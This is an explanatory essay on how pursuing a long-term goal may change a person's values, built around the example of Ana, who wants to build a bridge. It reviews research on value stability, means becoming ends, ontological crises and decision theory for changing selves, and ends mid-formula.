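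The Australian group is the most useful for Ana because Bardi and colleagues also asked what had happened to people in the meantime. Each event had a score, from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher totals tended to change their values more (r = .25). Age mattered less, and age and events together accounted for only about 8% of the differences in how much people's values changed.

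An eventful life did not predict which of a person's values would change. Tradition was the only one of eleven values that changed significantly more in people with eventful lives, and it could become either more or less important to them. With eleven tests, that one result could also be due to chance. If Ana has a child, moves to the capital and loses her father, we should expect her values to change somewhat more, but we can't predict from this study whether she will care more or less about the river.

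When one value became more important to someone, its neighbours on the circle usually rose a little too, and the opposing values fell. Learning to handle officials might lead Ana to value influence for its own sake, and her universalism might then weaken, since it lies opposite power on the circle. But the circle's two dimensions accounted for only about a third of the variation in how people's values changed, so many people will have changed in other ways.

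Values also change slowly in larger samples. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75, from a national probability sample, for three years. Their value priorities were highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values (which include tradition, conformity and security), whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

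Three years is short compared with the ten that Ana's programme takes. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years. It concluded that values continue to develop in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life, and presented this as a correction to the consensus that adults' values are fixed. One panel consisted of 1,209 highly educated peace activists, who resemble Ana more than most research subjects do because they had a cause. But an activist could leave the peace movement or stay in it whether or not her general values changed.

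Long studies like these are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports only a handful of longitudinal studies of adult values, most of which used convenience samples and intervals of three months to three years. Other research compares older and younger people at a single point in time. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out that such a comparison can't separate the effects of age from those of generation. If fifty-year-old engineers care more about security than twenty-year-old engineers, the older group may have changed with age or may have grown up in harder times.

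Hardship doesn't always change people's values. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, suggest that consistent values may have helped their respondents get through the often difficult circumstances many of them reported.

### Did the path change them, or did they choose it because of who they were?

Suppose police officers value obedience more than other people do. Police work may have made them that way, or people who already valued obedience may have joined the police. Psychologists call the first process socialization and the second self-selection. We can't distinguish them by surveying serving officers, because either could produce this difference.

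In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues tested whether people choose settings that match their values, and whether those settings then change their values. They measured people near the start of police training, university or life in a new country, and again later, and predicted which values would fit each setting. The fit should be there at the start if people choose settings that match their values, and it should improve if the setting changes them.

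#### Police trainees

Eighty-one trainees in an English police force filled in the Schwartz Value Survey in their second week, before they had worked alongside officers on the street. Nine months later, after prison placements and their first arrests, 39 of them filled it in again. Bardi and colleagues predicted that police work would suit people who valued conformity and power and cared less about self-direction.

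The trainees already fitted this description in week two. Compared with 912 Britons of similar age, their standardized scores were 0.73 higher on conformity, 0.56 higher on power and 0.21 lower on self-direction. Standardizing made the scores comparable, since the other Britons had answered a shorter questionnaire.

Nine months of police work did not measurably strengthen the fit. On the survey's nine-point scale, conformity fell by 0.17, power stayed the same and self-direction rose by 0.10. Neither change was statistically significant, and both were the opposite of what socialization would predict.

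With 39 people, however, the study could reliably detect only changes of about half a standard deviation or more. The power scale was also unreliable. Bardi and colleagues removed its item on wealth because it was inconsistent with the others, and the two remaining items were still only moderately consistent with each other. They could easily have missed a small effect of police work.

#### Psychology and business students

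Going to university is closer to what Ana does. Bardi and colleagues compared 131 psychology students with 65 business students at an English university, and measured their values at the start of their first, second and third years. The researchers expected psychology to suit people who valued benevolence and universalism, and business to suit people who valued power.

The two groups differed in this way at the first measurement. Psychology students rated benevolence 0.46 points higher, universalism 0.51 points higher and power 1.19 points lower than business students did. But the measurement took place during their first month at university, and a few weeks among business students may have been enough to make people's values more like theirs.

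To rule this out, Bardi and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 107 prospective students, 8 to 11 months before their courses were due to start. All of them were at least quite sure of their choice of subject. The future psychology students already rated benevolence 0.35 points higher, universalism 0.52 points higher and power 1.29 points lower than the future business students did, so teaching on the courses had not caused these differences.

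Two years of study did not widen the gap. Benevolence, universalism and power did not change significantly in either group. Some of the psychology students' other values did change, with stimulation and hedonism becoming slightly more important to them.

One finding hints that individuals changed more than the averages suggest. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more since their first year (β = .32), and those considering a high-paying career had come to value benevolence less (β = −.19). We can't tell whether their values changed before or after they became interested in these careers. Bardi and colleagues also ran a separate analysis for each career and each value, which makes it more likely that some of the links arose by chance.

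#### Polish migrants

The third group had moved from Poland to Britain. Within three months of arriving, 418 newcomers answered the first survey. Bardi and colleagues analysed the 151 who stayed in Britain and answered twice more, at nine-month intervals.

From the beginning, the migrants differed from other Poles of similar age. They valued self-direction and stimulation more, and power, security, conformity and tradition less. All six differences were in the direction of the values common in Britain.

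Unlike the trainees and the students, the migrants then went on to change in the direction of their new surroundings. Bardi and colleagues compared the migrants' whole profile of ten values with that of British people at each stage. The size of the difference was .31 on arrival, .26 after nine months and .16 after eighteen. (The paper labels these figures *d*, but recalculating them from its F statistics shows that they are partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation goes with belonging to one group or the other.)

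The two individual values that changed significantly are weak evidence for socialization. Self-direction rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the migrants had arrived at roughly the British level and ended up well above it. Power rose by about a third of a standard deviation, although Bardi and colleagues had predicted a fall because people in Britain value power less than people in Poland do. The migrants had arrived valuing it less than either group, so the rise did bring them closer to the British. It might also mean that they had settled in, since people who have just arrived in a country and have no proper job may not be thinking about status yet.

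Bardi and colleagues conclude that values change more when more of a person's life changes. A police trainee keeps her home and friends, and if she values independence, she can pursue it at weekends. A migrant has a new job, language, home and circle of friends all at once, so she has fewer settings in which to live by her old priorities. The results for the three groups fit this explanation, but the groups also differed in size, age and length of follow-up. Too short a follow-up probably doesn't explain the students' results, because the study followed them longer than the migrants and still found no average change in the values that suited their courses.

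If this is right, leaving the village may affect Ana's values more than the engineering course does. She starts out as a villager who wants a bridge and ends up in a city, among engineers, with a different daily life. We should also be careful about comparing her with the neighbours who stayed. If she cares less about tradition than they do at twenty-nine, she may well have cared less at nineteen, which may be part of why she left.

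### Does higher education change students in other ways?

Other research on students is less consistent. In the 2009 studies, first-year university students came to value power more and benevolence less over a year. The 15-year-olds, who were still at school, changed in the same two ways over nine months. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* followed 465 high-school students for three years and also found that benevolence became less important relative to other values, while dominance over others became more important. Growing up, rather than university, could therefore explain the change in the first-year students.

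Bardi and colleagues also describe earlier research on particular courses. In a study by Serge Guimond, engineering students came to favour harsher treatment of criminals during their studies, while social science and art students, who had begun with similar views, did not. An Indian study followed business students through their degree and found that they came to value their own success more and benevolence less. But in Israel, economics students finishing their first degree valued power and achievement about as much as those just starting. That study found no sign that the course had changed students' values, although it compared two groups rather than following the same people.

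Guimond's result is the one that should worry Ana, but it concerns attitudes, judgments about particular matters such as the death penalty. Bardi and colleagues expect attitudes to change more easily than values, because a value like benevolence is connected to many more of a person's beliefs about herself. Ana may therefore become stricter about contractors who break the law and still care as much as before about whether villagers drown.

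### What happens when people change themselves on purpose?

Ana also trains herself to be disciplined, and discipline is a personality trait. A trait is a stable tendency to behave or feel in certain ways, while a value is something a person considers important. Psychologists usually measure five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Discipline is part of conscientiousness.

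*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined data on 166,971 participants from eight long-running panels in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. It estimated that average conscientiousness is about half a standard deviation higher at age 90 than at 15, with considerable rises and falls in between. No researcher was trying to cause these changes. Wright and colleagues describe the evidence that people can change their traits through targeted programmes as promising but still at an early stage.

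We can't tell from evidence about traits whether Ana will keep her values. Someone who learns to get up at five and finish what she starts has become more conscientious, and she could use that discipline to build a bridge, make a fortune or win at chess. Bardi and colleagues point out that trait questionnaires include recurring behaviour and value questionnaires do not, so a person can behave differently for years while her values stay the same. Discipline might therefore be one of the safer things for Ana to improve, though not completely safe, because traits and values are correlated and none of this research shows that changing one leaves the other unchanged.

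Researchers have also had some success in changing values directly. Milton Rokeach, one of the founders of this field, designed an intervention that showed people inconsistencies among their values, or between their values and their behaviour. He thought that people would change a value to restore consistency. In a laboratory experiment by Gregory Maio and colleagues, described in the 2009 paper, changing one kind of value also raised the values that go with it and lowered those on the opposite side of the circle.

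So if Ana tries to care less about the officials' flattery, her other priorities might change too, and perhaps she would become more concerned about the villagers. But in Maio's work the experimenters chose the value and applied the pressure; the participants did not set out to change themselves.

It is also unclear how long such changes last. Bardi and Goodwin define value change as any change in how a person rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, even a temporary one, so a shift that disappears overnight would count. A comparison of people questioned at different times found that security became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level. If Ana cared less about the river for ten years, that would be much more serious than if she did so for a week.

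### Could Ana see the change coming?

Ana could take precautions if people could predict how their values will change, but the best-known evidence suggests that they expect too little change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change in the next. At every age, people believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. This belief led people to overpay for future chances to enjoy what they currently liked.

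Most of the studies recruited people through the website of a French television show, so the sample was large but far from representative. A more serious problem, raised by Jarrett (2013) in *"The End of History Illusion" illusion*, is that the finding relies on what people remember about their earlier selves, when it needs data on how much they actually changed. If a forty-year-old predicted her next decade correctly but exaggerated how different she was at thirty, the results would look the same as if she had underestimated how much she would change.

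Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, repeated the comparison with Schwartz's ten values. They asked 82 British and 135 Chinese undergraduates to rate how important each value was to them now, and how important it had been ten years ago or would be in ten years. The British students recalled an average change of 1.61 points per value and expected 1.09, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations. The Chinese students recalled 1.18 and expected 1.10, which was not a significant difference.

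Both groups therefore expected almost the same amount of change, and the British students reported more than the Chinese students did only when they looked back. This fits Jarrett's suspicion that the effect may come from memory. Guo and Spina's explanation is that the past feels further away to the British, and people assume that more changes over a longer time. But when they asked students how much their values had changed or would change overall, the British students expected less future change than the Chinese students did, so memory can't fully explain the difference.

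The students' age makes the result harder to interpret. They were about twenty on average, so "ten years ago" meant childhood. A student who says she has changed more since she was ten than she will by thirty may be right. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* makes a similar point about adults between 18 and 40, who thought they had become more open over the past ten years and expected no further change. Studies of personality find that openness does rise until adolescence and then levels off.

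Wright and colleagues had the data on actual change that Jarrett wanted, though they used it to study a different question. They asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with panel data. People rated the Big Five traits as more stable than almost everything else, including health, income and self-esteem. In the panel data, the traits changed about as much as many of these other characteristics, and sometimes more. None of the 27 other characteristics tracked had a significantly larger total change than conscientiousness.

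People seem to underestimate how much personality changes, at least compared with other parts of life. But these participants were judging the traits of people in general. To find out whether Ana can predict her own values, researchers would have to record her prediction at nineteen and measure her values again at twenty-nine.

This evidence gives Ana a reason to doubt her confidence in choosing between 0.60 and 0.05 when she enrolled, but it doesn't show which number is right. If she feels sure at nineteen that she will always care about the river, people of every age in the French survey also expected to stay roughly as they were.

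### How much change is typical?

If scores follow a bell curve, the two-year retest correlation of .60 means that about 70 of every 100 people who score above the middle of their group on benevolence will still be above it two years later. If the first scores did not predict the later ones, 50 would be. After a month, when the correlation is .90, the number is about 86. Since about 14 people cross over within a month, some of the 30 who cross over in two years have probably not changed at all.

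Ana's general concern for other people is therefore more likely than not to survive a few years of study, though it would not be surprising if it weakened. But she could stay just as benevolent and lose interest in her bridge, which is only one way of acting on that benevolence, and these questionnaires would record no change.

The studies may also have lost their most informative participants. Of the 81 police trainees, 42 were missing from the second measurement. Bardi and colleagues checked that the missing trainees had started out with similar values, but couldn't tell from this what they wanted later. Any who left because they no longer wanted to be police officers had changed their goal. Likewise, the migration analysis excluded 40 people who answered the last survey but had gone back to Poland.

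To study Ana's question, researchers would ask people to name an outcome they wanted and explain why. Years later, they would ask everyone, including those who quit, whether they still wanted it and for the same reason. Schwartz's questionnaires and the Big Five can't answer her question, because a person can stop caring about a bridge without changing her answers to them.

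## How does working towards an outcome change what a person wants?

Ana's general concern for other people will probably survive engineering school, but her wish for a bridge is more likely to change because she spends ten years working on it. During those years she practises certain skills every day, enjoys praise for some of them, joins a profession, learns how rivers behave and has time to think about why she is doing all this. Each of these can change what she wants, and some do so faster the more seriously she takes the bridge.

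### The means becomes an end

People sometimes come to want something for its own sake that they first wanted only as a means. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), gave the example of money. At first people value it only for what it will buy, but they associate it so closely with the things they want that many come to care more about having it than using it. This desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it would buy fade. Mill thought that power, fame and virtue can become ends in the same way.

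In his chapter *Hedonism*, the philosopher G. E. Moore objected that this contradicts Mill's claim that people desire nothing except happiness. Mill had tried to avoid the contradiction by saying that money becomes a part of the miser's happiness. For Ana it doesn't matter who is right, since Moore and Mill agree that people can want money for its own sake.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but then continue without them, which he called functional autonomy. For example, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A student who takes a subject because the class meets at a convenient hour becomes absorbed in it for life.

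Another psychologist, William McDougall, had raised a good objection to this idea. If skills can turn into motives, the skills people have practised most should drive them hardest, but nobody is passionate about getting dressed. Allport replied that only unfinished skills drive people. A child who is learning to walk does it for the sake of walking, but once walking becomes automatic, it is just a way to get somewhere. Science and art never become automatic because their problems never run out.

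If Allport is right, we can guess which of Ana's means she will come to want for their own sake. Getting up at five will become automatic, and then she will do it only when she has some reason to. But there will always be another engineering problem for her to solve, so her interest in engineering could continue even after she has built a successful bridge.

Habit could explain some of Allport's evidence more simply. He cites rats that learned a task when they were hungry and often went on performing it when they were full. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) treat habit as a process separate from the pursuit of goals, so the rats could have continued without any new motive. The sailor is harder to explain this way, because habits respond to familiar circumstances and he misses the sea while sitting in a bank. By the same test, Ana had come to want engineering if she pined for it after taking an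 office job, and it was probably only a habit if she never missed it.

More recent experiments test whether people enjoy an activity for itself. *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) proposes that they do when the activity and its goal merge in their minds, which it calls means-ends fusion. It lists four conditions that encourage fusion: the activity and the goal repeatedly occur together, the link between them is unique, they seem similar, and the goal follows soon after the activity.

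Experimenters have tested how the timing of a reward affects motivation. In one study that Fishbach and Woolley review in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, paid participants read an excerpt from a book. Those who expected an immediate bonus enjoyed the reading more than those who expected it in a month, and more often chose to continue reading in their free time. Woolley and Fishbach's *It's about time* also compared an immediate bonus with no bonus, and found that the immediate bonus increased interest in the task. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* reached a similar conclusion for some tasks.

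Rewards can also make people less interested in an activity. Chicago Booth, a business school, describes a compilation of 101 studies in which people who had been paid for an activity did less of it after the payment stopped than people who had never been paid. Fishbach and Woolley attribute this to a change in the activity's purpose. Children who had been drawing to express themselves lost interest after researchers gave them an award for it, because drawing had become a way to get awards. Employees expect to be paid, so payment rarely has this effect on them.

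Ana's bridge is ten years away, so on this theory her studies should fuse with it only weakly. Solving a problem pleases her the same afternoon. She will probably come to enjoy engineering for these quick satisfactions, which she could get from working on any bridge. But the experiments used short tasks and didn't test whether a means can displace its goal. *The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees’ intrinsic motivation* describes the theory as one in which the goal changes how the activity seems but the activity doesn't change the goal.

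If so, Ana gains a love of engineering and keeps her wish for the bridge, and the two compete for her time. A firm in the capital offers her a harder bridge to build, and then another. Her newer concerns come to outweigh her wish for the first bridge. She could roughly foresee this by asking older engineers why they still do the work. But at nineteen, her wish for the bridge gives her a reason to *encourage* the change, because a student who enjoys engineering is more likely to finish the degree.

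The bridge can also turn from a means into an end. Suppose that at nineteen Ana wants the bridge only because people are drowning. After ten years of drawing it, she may want it for its own sake and turn down a ferry that could run next month. The villagers would think she had never changed, although she now has a new final goal.

### Reward attaches value to new things

Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, suggest how a brain might produce such changes. When an animal gets something it needs, such as food, its brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the actions that led to it. Anything that reliably predicts the reward then becomes rewarding too, so the animal starts to pursue it. Herd and colleagues call this change in preferences "motivation drift". Their examples include people who learn to like exotic foods and people who collect stamps while their neighbours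 go hungry.

This may be part of how means become ends, and Herd and colleagues, like Mill, use money as an example. But something can become rewarding in this way without being useful. Suppose Ana gives a talk and is pleased when an official praises it. After several such evenings, she looks forward to the invitation, the panelled room and the official's kind words, even if none of them brings the bridge any closer. If her work on the bridge meanwhile brings her only forms and refusals, she may begin to avoid that work, and eventually the subject. Usually newer concerns would come to outweigh the bridge, but she could also become the Ana who no longer cares about it in this way.

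Ana's firm wish for the bridge offers little protection, because she rarely checks these small choices against it. Herd and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing. In model-based choice, an agent predicts what each option would lead to and evaluates the result. In model-free choice, it relies on how often similar situations have brought rewards, which takes much less computation. People seem to use model-based reasoning for only some of their decisions, but the argument for goal preservation depends on the agent using it whenever its goal is at stake. Ana would reason that way about a hypnotist, but probably not about whether to accept a dinner invitation.

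She can know in advance that praise is pleasant, but she can't easily predict which pleasures she will come to crave. She is more likely to notice afterwards, as she did when she caught herself seeking the officials' flattery.

Herd and colleagues argue from theory and report no experiment of their own. Research on animals supports the basic mechanism. Fishbach and Woolley, for instance, describe a pigeon that pecks for food and becomes visibly excited while still pecking. Using the same mechanism to explain why an engineer loses interest in her village takes a good deal of extrapolation.

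### New company brings new standards

Ana may at first go along with her colleagues' views about what counts as good work just to fit in, but Allport observed that people often become what they at first only pretend to be. He describes a professional hostess who grows fond of a role she used to find annoying and is unhappy without it. Ana might defend a standard in meetings because engineers are supposed to, then get used to judging other people's work by it, and finally mind when her own work falls short, even if nobody else would notice.

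Once a person holds such a standard, it can override her other interests. Allport's good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards cost him money.

Suppose the engineers at Ana's firm admire long spans and elegant details. A plain timber footbridge would serve the village, but she now finds timber embarrassing and holds out for steel cable and a regional grant. If she would still refuse timber after learning that it was just as safe and could be built by the summer, she has a standard that she didn't have at nineteen, and the villagers are waiting because of it. She would then differ from the Ana who has only changed her plan, though the two look alike. If her colleagues also teach her that footbridges waste an engineer's time, she may give up the bridge for newer concerns.

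Allport's example of the hostess is only an anecdote, and she may have been sociable before she took the job. Bardi and colleagues found that Polish migrants' values changed after they arrived, which is better evidence that the people around someone affect what that person wants.

Ana knows that she will have new colleagues, but she may not notice when their standards become hers. Fishbach and Woolley point out that social influence includes much more than obeying orders. People also conform, copy role models and make others part of their sense of who they are, so it is hard to tell where outside control ends. Ana can pick up her colleagues' admiration for long spans without anyone ordering her to, so she never gets an order she could refuse.

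A firm wish for the bridge could help here, because people have some choice about whom they spend time with. Ana could work in a town near the village or spend her summers at home. But she needs other engineers to teach her how to build, and they will also teach her what they think is worth building.

### What counts as a bridge?

Ana stated her aim using the concepts she had at nineteen. She took "a safe bridge" to mean one that would not fall down. An engineer knows that every bridge has some probability of failing, so no bridge is safe in that sense. Her old aim does not specify how low the probability has to be.

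Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes this problem in general terms. It defines an agent's ontology as its model of the world, including the states the world can be in. Suppose an agent's utility function scores each state in its model. If the agent switches to a better model with different states, the function may not be defined for any of them, and the agent can't plan until it resolves this. De Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Then it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

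De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state back into the old model. He looks for a map φ that takes a state s in the new model to the old state it most resembles, or to a mixture of old states. The agent then gives s the score

U(φ(s)),

taking the average if φ(s) is a mixture. To find φ, he also introduces a second map from the old model to the new one. He adjusts the two maps together until each model, with the help of the translation, predicts as closely as possible what the other predicts about movements and observations.

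He tried this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the positions in between look alike. It then discovers there are five positions. A computer search found a map that matches each end of the four-position corridor to the same end of the five-position one, so the right-hand end still scores 1 and every other position scores 0. Most people would expect this answer.

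The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third position from the left, which in a corridor of four is also the second from the right. In a corridor of five, these are different places. De Blanc's map gives a score of 1 to the second position from the right and about 0.5 to the third from the left. But the original goal gives no reason to prefer either, because both descriptions referred to the same place when the agent acquired it. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, not on why the agent wanted to stand there.

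At nineteen, Ana likewise made no distinction between "a bridge" and "a safe way across". Then she learned that the river shifts its channel every few decades, so a bridge could end up over dry gravel, while a ferry could move with the water. She now had to decide which of the two she wanted, and she might come to accept a ferry. She would probably say that she had *realised* what she wanted all along. But perhaps there was no fact to discover, because at nineteen she had never needed to tell the two apart. Asking her younger self wouldn't settle this either, because her answer might depend on how we taught her the new concepts.

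She can expect her studies to change some of her concepts, but she can't say how, because she would already need the new concepts to do so. However firmly she wants the bridge, she can prevent this change only if she stops learning, and then she couldn't build anything. If she insists on building exactly what she imagined at nineteen, the bridge may end up over gravel.

De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models. He adds that humans face ontological crises too, and recommends finding out how they resolve them.

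### Reflection makes values more systematic

Ana might say she cares about her drowned brother, the other villagers, the children who wade across to school and careful work. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes how someone might simplify such a list by finding a broader value and coming to see the old ones as examples of it, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

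Anyone who adopts a new value this way has to balance keeping it simple against preserving the values they already have, which Ngo calls conservatism. Utilitarianism implies many conclusions that conflict with ordinary intuitions, so he thinks it attracts mainly people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

Suppose Ana decides that everything on her list comes down to preventing avoidable deaths. She used to want the bridge for itself, but now she wants it only as a way to prevent deaths. A vaccination programme in another district would prevent more deaths for the same money, so she loses interest in the bridge. Unlike her switch to digging wells, this decision changes her values, because the villagers no longer have special importance to her, though she may feel that she has only come to understand her values better. If she had stopped at a less general value, such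 as safe crossings for the village, she would have accepted a ferry instead of the bridge.

A person's values can instead become more specific, which Ngo calls value concretization. For example, someone who wants to do good in general may gradually come to care mainly about one cause. If Ana had left home with only a vague wish to be useful, ten years of work on one river might have made her *more* attached to the bridge.

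Ngo argues from examples like these and offers no experiments on people. He also warns that the urge to systematise seems strongest in morality, and that people rarely feel it about their taste in food, for example. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a comment on his essay, suggests that even the urge to systematise morality may be limited to modern, educated Westerners, who learned to systematise from science and then applied the habit to their values. If so, Ana might learn to do this at engineering school.

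Ana has a better chance of stopping this change than most of the other changes, because it can happen while she is deliberately thinking about her aims. She may not foresee where her reasoning will lead, but she can reject any conclusion that leaves her brother's river without a bridge. She would then have to live with values that don't fit together neatly, as most people do.

### What keeps an aim in place

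Several forces work against these changes, but believing strongly in the bridge may be a weaker one than Ana would expect. Fishbach and Woolley describe a study in which people rated their New Year's resolutions in January. Two months later, those who had enjoyed pursuing a resolution were more likely to have kept it up, but its long-run importance did not predict whether they had. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* suggests this is because people give less weight to later benefits. In a gym experiment, people who had to choose the exercise they enjoyed most did about 50% more repetitions than people who had to choose the one they thought most effective.

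So Ana's commitment will probably last longer if some of the work on the bridge is pleasant now. She could build a model of it with the village children. But she has to be careful about what she enjoys, because if it's mainly solving engineering problems, she can do that elsewhere.

People also want to finish work they have started. Allport cites an experiment in which people returned to a task after an interruption, even against considerable opposition. He adds that this desire grows stronger if nothing else occupies the person during the interruption. Ana has a career and a daughter, so she will seldom be that unoccupied.

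Habit can keep Ana working through periods when she cares less. Mill thought that a person with a settled purpose continues to act on it after the pleasure has faded, and that we often desire a thing only because we have got used to willing it. If Ana writes to the regional office on the first of every month, she may keep writing through a year in which she hardly thinks about the river. But the philosopher and psychologist William James, whom Wood and colleagues quote, observed that habits prompt us "under like circumstances", so she might stop writing when she moves to the capital.

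An aim is harder to lose when it has become part of a person's identity, because it no longer depends on a single reason. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on what values consist of, uses friendship as an example. A friendship includes habits of attention, memories and things that two people do better together. If the friends drift apart, one may start to care again after seeing the other in the street or taking up an activity that calls for the other's company. If Ana still thinks of herself as a girl from the river, floods in the news, her brother's birthday and the sight of any footbridge could each remind her of her aim.

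Herd and colleagues give a similar explanation for why some Christians who lose their faith still want to help the poor. Helping began as a way to follow God's word but became rewarding in itself, so the person still wants to help after losing the original reason, and finds a new one. The process that can make Ana's desire to do engineering compete with her desire for the bridge can therefore also preserve her desire for the bridge. If she first wanted the bridge because a priest told her it was her calling, she may go on wanting it after she stops believing him.

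If Ana promised her mother a bridge, she has a reason to build it even if she no longer wants one, and her mother can ask about it every New Year. Allport describes a woman who has a child unwillingly and looks after it at first because she fears the law and what the neighbours will say. With practice she comes to love the child, and later she stands by it even when the neighbours criticise her for doing so. Ana might likewise start building only because the villagers would be angry if she didn't, and want the bridge again by the time the cables are up.

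## When is a change of values growth, and can one choose it rationally?

Suppose Ana, at twenty-nine, lives happily in the capital and designs bridges for other places, while people in her home village still cross the river by boat and some of them drown. At nineteen she would have called this life a betrayal, and now she calls it growing up. Growth is a change of values for the better, but at each age Ana judges what is better by the values she holds then, so she favours those values both times.

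In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He finally had a child, became boring too, and was happy. She answers the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

She supposes that second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, are crucial to understanding the story. The man had wanted not to acquire a boring man's preferences, but once he had them he approved of them, so his second-order preferences had changed too. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that first-order and second-order preferences often change together. He also asks why second-order preferences should take priority when they conflict with first-order ones. If Ana longs for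 a quiet life and wishes she didn't, she could end the conflict by dropping the wish.

Someone who believes in objective values would say that neither the earlier nor the later Ana gets to decide whether the change is growth. On this view, some things are worth wanting whatever anyone thinks of them, and a person grows when she comes to care about them as much as they deserve. This explains how a person can be content but wrong about what matters. But to settle Ana's case, the view needs a correct answer to how much a footbridge is worth relative to a career, and Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, finds it implausible that every such choice has one right answer. Even if it does, Ana has to look for that answer using her current values.

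### Binding a later self

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case for siding with the earlier self. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man who asks as somebody else. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

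Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel that the man in front of her can't release her from her promise. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. But if the young man has in effect gone, nobody can release her. Ana could make a similar arrangement by depositing her savings with the village council and making her mother promise never to return them.

Much of the sympathy for the Russian probably comes from his cause. Suppose instead that a hard young landowner expects to grow kinder, so he ties up his estates to keep the peasants from ever having them, and his wife makes the same promise as the Russian's wife. He later changes as much as the Russian did, yet few people would want her to keep the promise. In a case from Pettigrew with less at stake, Fernando can irrevocably pledge a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires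 he will prefer to give the money to his children. Neither wish is corrupt, and it's much less clear than in the Russian's case that the younger self should get his way.

Binding also takes some freedom away from the later self. Many theorists hold that people become less autonomous when someone removes options they would have taken, and Pettigrew observes that this seems to apply when their earlier self removes them. We could reply that autonomy belongs to the whole person, who directs her own life by binding herself. But a rule that always held people to their earlier plans would give too much control to what he calls "the dead hand of the past." Under such a rule, if Ana had planned her whole life at nineteen, she could never act on a new aim.

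### A life that one cannot yet imagine

Perhaps the nineteen-year-old is in no position to judge. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some decisions can't be made by the usual method of rational choice, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, sets out Paul's argument in order to criticise it. Paul is concerned with experiences that radically change a person's point of view, including her preferences. Nobody can know what these experiences are like without having them. Paul's main example is having a child. If Ana can't know what it is like to be an engineer in the capital, she can't say how much that life would be worth to her, so she couldn't calculate its expected value even if she knew the probabilities.

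In one of Paul's examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they tell you that it's wonderful but that no human can understand why. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence that you should join them, because becoming vampires may have caused it.

You can't compare what the two lives would be like, so her solution is to choose based on whether you want to find out. Ana would go to the capital if she wanted to discover who she would become there.

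This seems wrong for someone like Ana, who mostly cares about something outside herself. She wants to know whether people will go on drowning, and she can value their lives without knowing how it feels to be an engineer. Paul's argument works better for choices people make mainly for the experience.

Chang doubts that many experiences are as opaque as Paul thinks, since we usually have some idea beforehand of what they will be like. Pettigrew instead replies that we can treat our future values as another uncertainty. Suppose Ana talks to ten engineers who grew up in villages. Seven love their lives, and she guesses that in their place she would rate hers at 90 out of 100. The other three are miserable, and in their place she would say 10. Her estimate is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66. Paul objects that someone who decides like this is relying on other people's statistics instead of her own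 sense of how she wants to live. That is a real drawback, but people often accept it when they take advice.

The ten interviews would help Ana predict what her later self will value, but she still has to decide how much that self's opinion should matter to her now. Ullmann-Margalit thought decision theory stops working here, and compared it to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or the cosmos. One example of her "small" decisions is a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes, who has nothing to deliberate about and just picks one (Oxford University Press, 2021). A "big" decision is hard because the person who will live with the result has different values from the person choosing.

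### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew thinks decision theory can handle these choices if we treat a person as a group. When Ana decides at nineteen, she decides on behalf of the girl she was and the woman she will be, as well as herself. She should therefore use a weighted average of what all of them want:

value of a life = Σ (weight of each self × how much that self values the life)

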